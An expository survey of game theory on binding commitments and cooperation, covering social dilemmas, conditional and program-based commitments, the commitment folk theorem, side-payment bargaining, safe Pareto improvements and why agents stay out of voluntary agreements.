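# Binding Commitments and Cooperation: Who Joins, Who Complies, and What Enforcement Changes

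## Background: social dilemmas, coordination games and binding commitments

A binding commitment is a promise about how one will act in a later interaction, backed by something that makes breaking it impossible or unprofitable. The everyday example is a contract with a damages clause, but deposits, treaties with sanctions and self-executing computer programs work on the same principle. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Its starting point is that agents who would all gain from cooperating often fail to do so. In a social dilemma, this happens because each agent can do better by not cooperating. In a coordination game, every agent wants to cooperate if the others do but isn't sure they will, so a commitment serves a different purpose there.

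### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person social dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
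| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: R = 1 is the reward for mutual cooperation, T = 2 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, S = −1 is the "sucker's payoff" that cooperator receives, and P = 0 is the penalty for mutual defection. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) uses these numbers, which describe a situation where each agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2.

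Defection is a dominant strategy here, meaning that it earns more than cooperation whatever the other agent does. It earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two agents who both reason correctly therefore earn 0 each, when they could have earned 1 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent could earn more by changing its own strategy alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues for using it as a prediction because if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one agent would have a reason to act differently. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting. Outcomes with one defector are not equilibria either, because the lone cooperator could raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. That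 leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out that the agents' problem in this game is that they have no way to make a credible promise. Better information doesn't help, because both agents already know everything about the game.

### The stag hunt

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the second game from a story by Rousseau. In the story, a deer hunt succeeds only if the hunters stay at their posts, but a hare runs past, and any of them could catch it alone.

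| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither strategy is dominant. If the other agent hunts stag, joining in pays 4 against 3 for the hare; if the other goes for the hare, hunting stag pays nothing. So the game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. (If agents may randomise there is a third, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4, but it collapses as soon as expectations shift slightly either way.)

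That 3/4 is also how confident an agent in the stag hunt must be that the other will turn up for hunting stag to be worth the risk. An agent who gave the other even odds of turning up would expect 2 from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, and would do better to hunt hare. Larger groups need more trust. Skyrms cites Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share while a thousand people cannot. If the payoffs stay the same but ten hunters must all turn up, each needs about 97 per cent confidence in each of the other nine, assuming their choices are independent.

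A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when it is repeated. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance of another round after each one, and agents choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy that cooperates until the other agent defects and never cooperates again. Two trigger players expect 2.5 each over the whole relationship. A permanent defector expects 2 against a trigger player, who gets −1, and two permanent defectors get 0. These payoffs have the structure of a stag hunt. Skyrms works through the same example with 2 added to every payoff and concludes that the prospect of future dealings has turned one cooperation problem into another without solving it. Binding commitments have the most to offer in games played only once, where agents lack even this help.

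### The public goods game

With more than two agents the usual social dilemma is the public goods game. Each of n agents starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c of it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, and everyone receives an equal share of it, whether or not they contributed:

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad 1 < r < n$$

Each unit in the pot is worth r to the group but returns only r/n to its contributor. With four agents and r = 2, a contributor gets back 0.5 for each unit, while the group gets 2. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed everything. The prisoner's dilemma above is this game with two agents, r = 4/3, and a choice between contributing 3 or nothing. Each agent gains 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that agent loses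 1 and the other gains 2.

### Why the order of moves matters

Nash equilibrium is too permissive for studying commitments made before play, because it allows plans that rest on threats agents would not want to carry out. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a second stage in which each agent, after seeing the result, may give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce the other's by 2. Both agents announce that they will cooperate and will punish a defector. If each believes the other, defecting yields 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 from mutual cooperation, so these plans form a Nash equilibrium. But once a defection has happened, neither agent would want to punish it, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by 1 without undoing any of the harm.

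Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such plans out. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning whatever remains of the game after any sequence of moves that all the agents have seen. The usual way to find one is backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe as working out the best last move first, then taking it as given when working out the move before. In the example, nobody pays for a fine at the last stage, so the first stage reduces to the dilemma without fines, and both agents defect.

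### What a commitment is

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) starts from this gap between what an agent announces and what it will later want to do. He looks for tactics that close the gap, and finds their essence in "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A commitment is an undertaking an agent makes before a game about how it will act in that game. It is binding if the agent cannot break it, or would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

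A prediction is a belief about what an agent will do, given what it wants. Suppose a shop tells its rival "if you cut prices, so will we", and would want to match the cut anyway. The shop has only described its incentives, and the rival could have predicted the response without being told.

An unenforced promise does not change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who have both promised to cooperate would each still gain 1 by defecting. Yet laboratory experiments find that people cooperate more after making such promises, which Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat as an open puzzle for theory. In the stag hunt, an announcement can lead to cooperation without enforcement. As Dafoe and colleagues explain, if announcing "stag" makes the other agent hunt stag, then hunting stag becomes the announcer's own best reply.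 A hare hunter in the table above also has nothing to gain from lying, because it earns 3 whatever the other agent does. In Myerson's version of the game, however, an agent who plans to be aggressive has a reason to seem friendly, because it earns 40 if the other is friendly and 20 otherwise.

A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another if the other acts in a certain way. Schelling is interested in threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, like the fine in the two-stage game. These deter only if the threatener is committed to carrying them out. Schelling also distinguishes threats from promises by who can release the committed party. The recipient of a promise can waive it, but a threat loses its force if its target can waive it, so the threatener's obligation has to be to someone else.

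Being able to bind oneself is valuable even though it looks like a burden. Schelling's example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. No firm wants to be sued, but it needs this right to borrow money, because nobody will lend to a firm they cannot sue.

### Removing an option or changing its price

Some commitments remove an option. An army that burns its boats cannot retreat, and an agent that has already handed control of its move to a program has nothing left to decide. Other commitments leave the option open but make the agent worse off for choosing it. Dafoe and colleagues call the first kind "hard" and the second "soft".

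Schelling illustrates the soft kind of commitment with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price paid for the house is above $16,000. At $17,000 the purchase would normally leave a surplus of $3,000, but the forfeit turns this into a loss of $2,000. No price above $16,000 is now worth paying, because the surplus would be below $4,000, which is less than the forfeit. The seller has to take the $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller can undermine the scheme by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Whoever is owed a penalty can waive it, so commitments that remove an option have an advantage when nobody can restore that option.

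The same arithmetic fixes how large a penalty must be in the prisoner's dilemma. Let f be the amount a defector loses. Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if R > T − f, which means f must exceed T − R = 1. It is the better reply to a defector if S > P − f, so f must exceed P − S, which is also 1. With f = 1.5 the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
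| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 0.5, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Cooperation is now dominant. The two thresholds, T − R and P − S, are equal only because of the payoffs chosen here. In a dilemma where P − S is larger than T − R, a penalty between the two values produces a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to cooperation but defecting is still the best reply to defection. Such a penalty makes cooperation possible, but the agents still need to trust each other.

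Deterrence also depends on the penalty an agent expects, which can be well below the written one. If an enforcer catches half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 2. Schelling notes that compliance is often hard to observe, so parties tie penalties and payments to something they can see. For example, a firm pays a salesman a commission on sales because it cannot measure his effort.

### Whether to join, and what to do afterwards

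So far the penalty has simply been there. In practice an agent usually has to accept a commitment before it can owe anything under it, and this splits its problem into three decisions:

1. whether to join the proposed commitment;
2. what to do in the game if the commitment forms;
3. what to do in the game if it does not.

In Han's prisoner's dilemma, a commitment forms only if both agents accept it. They split a joining cost ε, so two joiners who comply earn 1 − ε/2 each. Each agent makes three decisions with two options each, which gives eight possible plans. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, use the same three decisions for a game in which two firms do best by adopting different technologies. Song and Han let agents cooperate, defect or opt out of the game, which raises the number of plans to eighteen.

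Separating these decisions matters because they lead to different failures. An agent that joins and then defects is a false committer, and a large enough penalty deters it. An agent that declines to join and defects has broken no commitment, so the penalty doesn't apply to it, however large. An agent that cooperates even when no commitment has formed is exposed to the exploitation that the commitment was meant to prevent.

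### How evolutionary models work

Much of the theoretical work uses evolutionary game theory, in which agents copy others who earn more instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium. These models show which strategies end up common in the population. The papers by Han, by Song and Han, and by Ogbo and colleagues all use nearly the same procedure.

Take a population of N agents, typically 100, each with a fixed strategy and each earning its average payoff against all the others. At every step one random agent compares itself with another and copies the other's strategy with probability

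$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\text{other's payoff} - \text{own payoff})}}$$

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At β = 0, an agent copies another with probability one half, whatever their payoffs. At very large β, agents always copy a better earner. Han uses β = 0.1, citing experiments with people. Under this weak selection, an agent that sees another earning 1 more than itself copies it about 52.5 per cent of the time.

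Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy, which is called a mutation. Mutations are assumed to be so rare that each new strategy either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. The population is therefore almost always uniform, and the calculation gives the share of time it spends in each uniform state. A result of "60 per cent cooperation" means that everyone cooperates for 60 per cent of a very long run, not that six agents in ten cooperate on a given day. Ogbo and colleagues and Song and Han both cite work showing that the approximation holds for mutation rates well above the very small ones it formally assumes.

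Even weak imitation produces lopsided results, because small biases add up over many steps. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with N = 100 and β = 0.1, a single defector among 99 cooperators has about a one in ten chance of taking over the population, while a single cooperator among 99 defectors has about a four in a million chance. With only these two strategies, the population spends more than 99.99 per cent of its time defecting.

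Let π(A,B) be what strategy A earns against strategy B. A is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone uses it, any rare alternative earns less. Formally, for every alternative B, either π(A,A) > π(B,A), or the two are equal and π(A,B) > π(B,B). Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma, since 0 > −1. In the stag hunt both strategies are, since 4 > 3 and 3 > 0. In models of commitment, ties can prevent stability. Two strategies that both prescribe joining and complying, and differ only in what they prescribe when no commitment forms, earn the same in a population where everybody joins. Neither can then be stable against the other unless agents sometimes make mistakes about joining.

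Evolutionary stability doesn't settle which of two stable strategies will prevail. Risk dominance does, in large populations under these dynamics. A is risk dominant over B if

$$\pi(A,A) + \pi(A,B) > \pi(B,A) + \pi(B,B)$$

which amounts to earning more when half the population uses each strategy. In the stag hunt the sum is 4 + 0 = 4 for stag and 3 + 3 = 6 for hare, so hare is risk dominant. For defection against cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma the sums are 2 + 0 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0. The gap is 2 in both games, and with the same N and β the population spends the same share of time, over 99.99 per cent, hunting hare as it does defecting. An equilibrium that everybody prefers is, by this measure, worth no more than having no such equilibrium at all.

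That is probably too pessimistic about actual stag hunts. Skyrms reports a similar result for large populations with small random variation, but also mentions experiments in which people do hunt stag. He suspects the problem is the assumption that agents meet at random. In a model he developed with Robin Pemantle, agents learn whom to approach, and stag hunters find one another. If they do so faster than agents revise their strategies, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag by imitation.

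In the prisoner's dilemma, an enforced penalty has a comparable effect even when agents cannot choose their partners. Subtracting f from each of a defector's payoffs makes cooperation risk dominant when R + S > T + P − 2f, or f > (T + P − R − S)/2 = 1. Han derives the same threshold for the per-agent budget an institution needs for compliance to win out over false commitment. With f = 1.5, the population goes from defecting almost all the time to cooperating about 99 per cent of the time, if every defector has joined the commitment and so owes the penalty.

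## One-sided, conditional and joint commitments

Even under perfect enforcement, where no agent can break a commitment once it is in force, commitments differ in what they bind an agent to do and who has to agree to them. Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments by these two features. A unilateral commitment needs only one agent's decision, while a multilateral one needs the consent of several. Either kind can be unconditional or depend on what others do. Unilateral, unconditional commitments are probably the easiest to make, because an agent can often make one just by taking a step that is hard to reverse. They can solve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma.

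### Binding oneself alone

In the stag hunt, one hunter can settle the outcome for both by committing to hunt stag. The other then chooses between 4 for the stag and 3 for a hare, and no longer has to judge whether the first is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt stag. The committed hunter also earns 4, rather than the 3 from a hare, so it has a reason to commit even if the other offers nothing in return.

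If one agent in a prisoner's dilemma commits to cooperating, the other earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. The other defects, and the committed agent earns −1 when it could have had 0 by defecting. Giving both agents the option to commit doesn't help, because deciding whether to commit is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original. If both commit, each earns 1; if only one does, it earns −1 and the other earns 2; if neither does, each earns 0.

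Even in the stag hunt, the other hunter has to see the commitment. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that a first mover loses its advantage if the second mover observes its choice with even slight noise. Suppose the second hunter sees the first one's choice correctly 99 times in 100, and both expect hare. The second hunter, already certain that the first has chosen hare, will treat an apparent commitment to stag as an error and still hunt hare. The first hunter then does better to hunt hare too. Hunting stag together is still an equilibrium, but the commitment no longer rules out the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

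A commitment can also fix part of a plan and leave the rest open. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studies agents who first commit to using only some of their strategies and then play the game that remains. Such partial commitment is impossible in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where ruling out one of two actions fixes the other, but it is possible when the dilemma is repeated a known number of times. Without commitments, agents defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Renou finds that being able to commit can make play efficient in such games, meaning that no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

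In a two-round version, for example, each agent commits before the first round to cooperate in the second if both cooperated in the first, and to defect otherwise. Defecting in the first round then yields 2 + 0 and cooperating yields 1 + 1, so cooperation is just barely an equilibrium. If an agent skipped the commitment, hoping to earn 3 by cooperating first and then defecting, the other would notice before play began and defect from the start.

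### Cooperating only if the other does

Schelling, writing about bargaining and threats, argued that an agent may have to "commit himself to a conditional choice". Dafoe and colleagues point out that a single such commitment is enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma. If one agent commits to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other gets a payoff of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. This is straightforward when the committed agent moves second and can see the other's choice. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, remark that Schelling left it unclear whether his agents move in turn or at the same time.

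When they move at the same time there is no action to respond to, but an agent can still respond to the other's commitment. Give each agent a third action, K, which means "cooperate if the other also chose K, otherwise defect". The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other chooses K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
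| **K** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

K earns the same as defection against a cooperator or a defector, and 1 instead of 0 against another K. So K weakly dominates defection, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. K also beats unconditional cooperation in every column. If both agents choose K, each earns 1, and either one would get 0 by switching to defection.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. An agent that is certain the other will defect gains nothing by choosing K, because K also defects against a defector. But any chance that the other will choose K makes K strictly better. Mutual defection is also no longer evolutionarily stable, because K earns as much against a defector as another defector does, and more against K than a defector does. With 100 agents, β = 0.1 and only these two strategies, the imitation process described earlier spends over 99 per cent of the time with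 everyone choosing K.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the same structure with a divorcing couple, each of whom can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards tough ones. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant if the lawyers know each other's type.

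One agent's choice can sometimes depend on the other's even without a commitment. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2012) describes two prisoners who hire a lawyer. The lawyer meets them in random order and advises each to stay silent unless the other has already confessed. A prisoner who is advised to stay silent doesn't know whether the other has already chosen. Confessing earns 2 if the other has already stayed silent, and 0 if the other has yet to choose and will hear about the confession. The two cases are equally likely, so confessing earns 1 on average, the same as staying silent, and silence is an equilibrium. But only the first prisoner to choose can be punished, so this method supports fewer outcomes than binding commitments do.

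### When each commitment waits for the other

K works because it is defined to respond to the other agent's choice of K, not to whether the other ends up cooperating. Commitments that respond to actions can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise the same product for $500 and promise to charge $50 less than any competitor. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions does.

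One response is to add a rule for such cases. Bastianello and Ismail let agents make commitments that are conditional on actions, and look for outcomes that fit everyone's conditions. If only one outcome fits, or one is at least as good for everybody as all the others that fit, the agents play it. Otherwise everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. This makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but the result depends heavily on the rule. With four or more agents, every outcome becomes an equilibrium, including terrible ones, because agents can choose conditions under which any lone deviation leads to the worst payoff.

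Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoids the circle by having agents submit computer programs that read one another. This uses von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both agents submit the same program, which cooperates if the two files are identical and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and earn 1. If one agent submits a different program, the other agent's program defects, and the agent that switched earns at most 0. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

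The program only compares text, so it always finishes and never has to work out what the other program will do. Tennenholtz requires every program to reach a decision whatever it reads, and assigns a very bad payoff to anyone whose program doesn't. However, two programs that have the same meaning but different wording will defect against each other, because their texts don't match.

Kalai and colleagues generalise the idea to commitment devices of any kind, such as lawyers, advertisements or contracts. They require each device to specify an action for every device the other agent might choose. An advertisement that promises to meet any *posted* price meets this requirement, because the posted price is a number printed in the newspaper. An advertisement that promises to undercut any price by $50 does not, because it sets no price when the competitor prints the same text.

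### What the commitment folk theorem proves

An outcome is individually rational if each agent gets at least what it could secure when the other does its worst. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-person game, some set of commitment devices makes every individually rational outcome a Nash equilibrium, including any average of outcomes reached by a shared lottery. The devices are voluntary, meaning that an agent can always decline to commit and play any action, and the other's device cannot respond to which action it plays. The result is called a folk theorem after a similar one about repeated games, but commitments can achieve in one round what otherwise takes repeated play.

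In the proof, each agent submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The joint plan gives a probability for each pair of actions. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers, keep the fractional part of the sum, and use it as a random draw to pick a pair of actions. Neither agent can rig the draw, because if the other picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the plans differ, the devices play the fallbacks, which the agents choose so as to hold each other to the minimum.

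The shared draw matters in games where agents have to take turns at winning. Suppose two agents can each fight for a prize or relinquish it. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. When a shared coin toss decides which one fights, each gets 5 on average. Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem, but his programs randomise independently, so sometimes both agents fight and sometimes both relinquish. The best equal payoff such programs can reach in this game is 3⅛ each.

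The theorem assumes that agents know each other's payoffs, that each device reads the other without error, and that the devices fully determine what happens. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends it to agents with private information, using devices that can also disclose that information conditionally. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life.

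A more serious limitation is that the theorem allows many equilibria with different payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include payoffs of 1 each and 0 each. They also include 1.5 for one agent and 0 for the other, from a plan in which both cooperate half of the time and only the second agent cooperates in the other half. If one agent proposes the plan that gives 1 each and the other proposes the unequal plan, the plans don't match and both defect.

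Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably choose the same contract if they could talk first, even though nothing they said would be binding. Another approach is to offer agents fewer options. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proves that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome. But efficient outcomes can divide the payoffs differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs of 1 each and payoffs of 1.5 and 0 are both efficient.

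### Offers of payment, and contracts that everyone must accept

Agents can also try to change each other's incentives with money. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005), each agent can make a binding offer before play to pay the other an amount that depends on what both of them do. The offers cost nothing to make, courts enforce them, and everyone knows all the payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie find that agents often still fail to reach an efficient outcome, although economists often expect agents in this position to bargain their way to one, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase. Such offers can even lead to inefficient outcomes in games whose equilibria were efficient without them.

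In their example, contributing to a public good costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3.

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Do not contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, have made offers that would lead both to contribute, which would give them 2 each. Ann can do better by promising instead to return whatever Bob pays her, which cancels his offer, and to pay him slightly more than 1 if he contributes. Ann's best choice is then not to contribute, whatever Bob does. Bob can see this but contributes anyway, because contributing alone gives him −1 plus the payment, which is slightly more than the 0 he would get if neither contributed. Ann ends up with nearly 3. Bob could do the same to her, so offers that lead both to contribute would be safe from such changes only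 if they gave each agent 3, but the two have only 4 to share.

This failure depends on the payoffs, because Ann's manoeuvre earns her T − (P − S), which is more than R only if T + S > R + P. In the prisoner's dilemma used elsewhere in this section, both sums equal 1, so the manoeuvre gains her nothing. If each agent there offers the other exactly 1 for cooperating, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a shaky one, since each agent would do equally well by defecting. Jackson and Wilkie also find that the prospects for efficiency are generally better with three or more agents.

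Ann's manoeuvre works because Bob cannot refuse her new offer; he can only pay the money back. Okada (2018) changes this rule in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*. A randomly chosen agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. If anyone rejects it, there is a small chance that talks end and the agents play the original game; otherwise they start another round. Okada proves that an equilibrium with an efficient outcome exists. As the chance of a breakdown shrinks, the agents' payoffs approach the Nash bargaining solution, which divides the gains from agreement according to bargaining power, here an agent's probability of being the proposer. With equal probabilities, Ann and Bob get 2 each.

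Requiring both parties to consent can change how they divide the gain, even where one-sided offers are efficient. In Okada's example, a steel mill pollutes a laundry. At full output the mill earns 1 and the laundry 0. Halving the output would cost the mill 0.25 and bring the laundry 0.5. If the laundry can announce an offer without needing the mill's consent, it pays the mill 0.25 and keeps the whole net gain of 0.25. If both must consent and have equal bargaining power, each gains 0.125. This basic model assumes that everyone takes part in the talks, but some agents may have reason to stay out.

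Conditional and joint commitments are closely related. The payoffs in the table with K would be the same if K meant "sign a contract that binds both of us to cooperate once we have both signed", because an agent whose partner hasn't signed would defect anyway. Dafoe and colleagues give a real example with many parties, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States. Each state that joins commits, by its own decision, to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

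### Threats, clashes and unequal bargains

More commitment power is not always better, because an agent that can solve the prisoner's dilemma with a conditional commitment can also use one to take most of the gain. Suppose Ann's commitment combines a promise to cooperate with probability 0.6 if Bob cooperates and a threat to defect if he doesn't. Bob expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so he cooperates. Ann then expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

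Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that commitments can be used for threats as well as promises, and ask whether multilateral mechanisms such as contracts might favour cooperation over coercion. The example suggests that a right to refuse isn't enough to protect Bob. He would sign Ann's contract if it were the only one on offer, because 0.2 is better than nothing. In Okada's model, he is protected because he can refuse and then make his own proposal.

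One-sided commitments also give each side a reason to commit first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other has to swerve. But if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example in which two people want the same indivisible item. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, they get nothing. Either person can therefore get 3 by being the first to commit to insisting, but if both commit at the same time, they both get 0.

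A joint contract can prevent this. Each person seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and the contract awards the item to one of them if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. Choosing at random guarantees an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other person does.

Agents that make conditional commitments can still clash if they misjudge each other. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) consider two people whose AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but yields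 to a program that always demands its own. The best reply to such a program is one that never yields, so both people submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a remedy for losses like this one, and DiGiovanni and colleagues develop the idea for programs that read each other. A safe Pareto improvement changes the agents' strategies so that nobody is worse off, whatever the original strategies would have done, and someone is better off in at least some cases. For example, two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each party as likely to get the territory as it would have been to win the war.

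In the meeting game, each person keeps the program they would otherwise have submitted as a default and adds a renegotiation step. The new program checks whether the other person's program can renegotiate too. If it can, the program works out what the two defaults would do. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they play it. In all other cases they play the defaults. Both could propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, which would give each person 1 instead of 0.

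DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the step never lowers an agent's expected payoff, even though it shows that the agent is willing to compromise, provided the agent is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. This means that if no renegotiation takes place, the other program must treat the new program exactly as it would have treated the default. They find this plausible, since a program that only adds a way out of shared losses gives others little reason to respond differently. To conclude that agents will add the step, they must also assume that agents do so when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. As in the folk theorem, programs must also read each other accurately, and agents must know each other's payoffs.

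Agents might still disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. Under a similar assumption about punishment, agents have no reason to reject sets that guarantee each of them the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, the efficient outcomes pay 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, so the guarantee is 1 each. They also show that agents may have no incentive to go beyond this minimum.

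How much the guarantee helps depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't help at all. The outcome in which one agent defects on a cooperator is efficient, because any change would leave the defector worse off, so the lowest efficient payoff is −1. Renegotiation also doesn't help Bob when Ann commits to cooperate only 60 per cent of the time. The resulting payoffs, 1.4 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob, are already efficient, so any change that gave Bob more would give Ann less.

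## The decision to join: why some agents stay outside a binding agreement

When two agents consider a contract that commits both to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by refusing to sign, because both then defect. With three agents, the two who are willing to sign may still do better by cooperating with each other than by defecting. If the third shares the benefit of their cooperation, it can refuse to sign and leave the cooperating to them.

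Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, gives an example in which three agents have 1 unit each, and every unit put into a common pot returns 0.6 to each of them. If nobody contributes, each keeps 1. If all three sign a contract to contribute everything, each gets 1.8. If only two sign, they get 1.2 each, which is still more than 1. The outsider also gets 1.2 from the pot and keeps its own unit, so it ends up with 2.2. Each agent would therefore prefer to be the outsider, provided the other two sign.

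Even perfect enforcement binds only the members of an agreement, so an agent can stay outside and count on the members to keep contributing. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem. An agreement that produces a public good is itself a public good, so each agent would rather let the others form it.

### Talks that nobody has to attend

The Coase theorem holds that voluntary bargaining leads to efficient outcomes. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argue that "voluntary" must mean agents are free to stay away from the talks as well as to turn down an agreement, and they object that earlier treatments overlook the first freedom. They therefore use a two-stage game. Each agent first decides independently whether to take part, and those who do then bargain and settle on whatever is best for them as a group.

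The game is simplest when the public good comes in one size, such as a footbridge. Suppose the bridge costs 10, six agents value it at 4 each, and those who take part in the talks split the cost equally. Two participants won't build it, because it is worth only 8 to them together, but three or more will.

In one equilibrium, exactly three agents take part. Each pays 3.33 for a net gain of 0.67, and if one of them stayed away, the other two wouldn't build the bridge. The three outsiders gain 4 each. This outcome is efficient, since the group gets a bridge worth 24 for 10. In another equilibrium, nobody takes part, because an agent who joined alone would achieve nothing.

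There are twenty possible trios, and nothing in the game tells the agents which one should come. Suppose they can't coordinate, and each comes with the same probability p. An agent who comes gains 4 − 10/3 if exactly two others come, because the bridge then depends on it. If three or more others come, they would have built the bridge anyway, and the agent has only volunteered for a share of the cost. In equilibrium the two effects balance:

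$$\Pr(2)\left(4-\frac{10}{3}\right)=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\Pr(k)\,\frac{10}{k+1}$$

Here Pr(k) is the probability that k of the other five come. The solution is p ≈ 0.195, so three or more agents come only about 9 per cent of the time. With twelve agents, this drops to about 5 per cent, even though the bridge is worth twice as much to the group. Healy (2007) notes the same pattern in Dixit and Olson's model, where the chance of an efficient outcome falls as the group grows when agents randomise.

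Dixit and Olson find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient equilibrium disappears with even very small transaction costs. The bridge example shows one way this can happen. Suppose attending the talks takes each agent some time, whether or not the talks succeed. Any three agents who attend will build the bridge, because their time is already spent. A fourth can therefore stay away without preventing the bridge from being built, so only groups of exactly three are stable. Each member gains 0.67 from the bridge. If agents value the time needed to attend at more than that, nobody comes.

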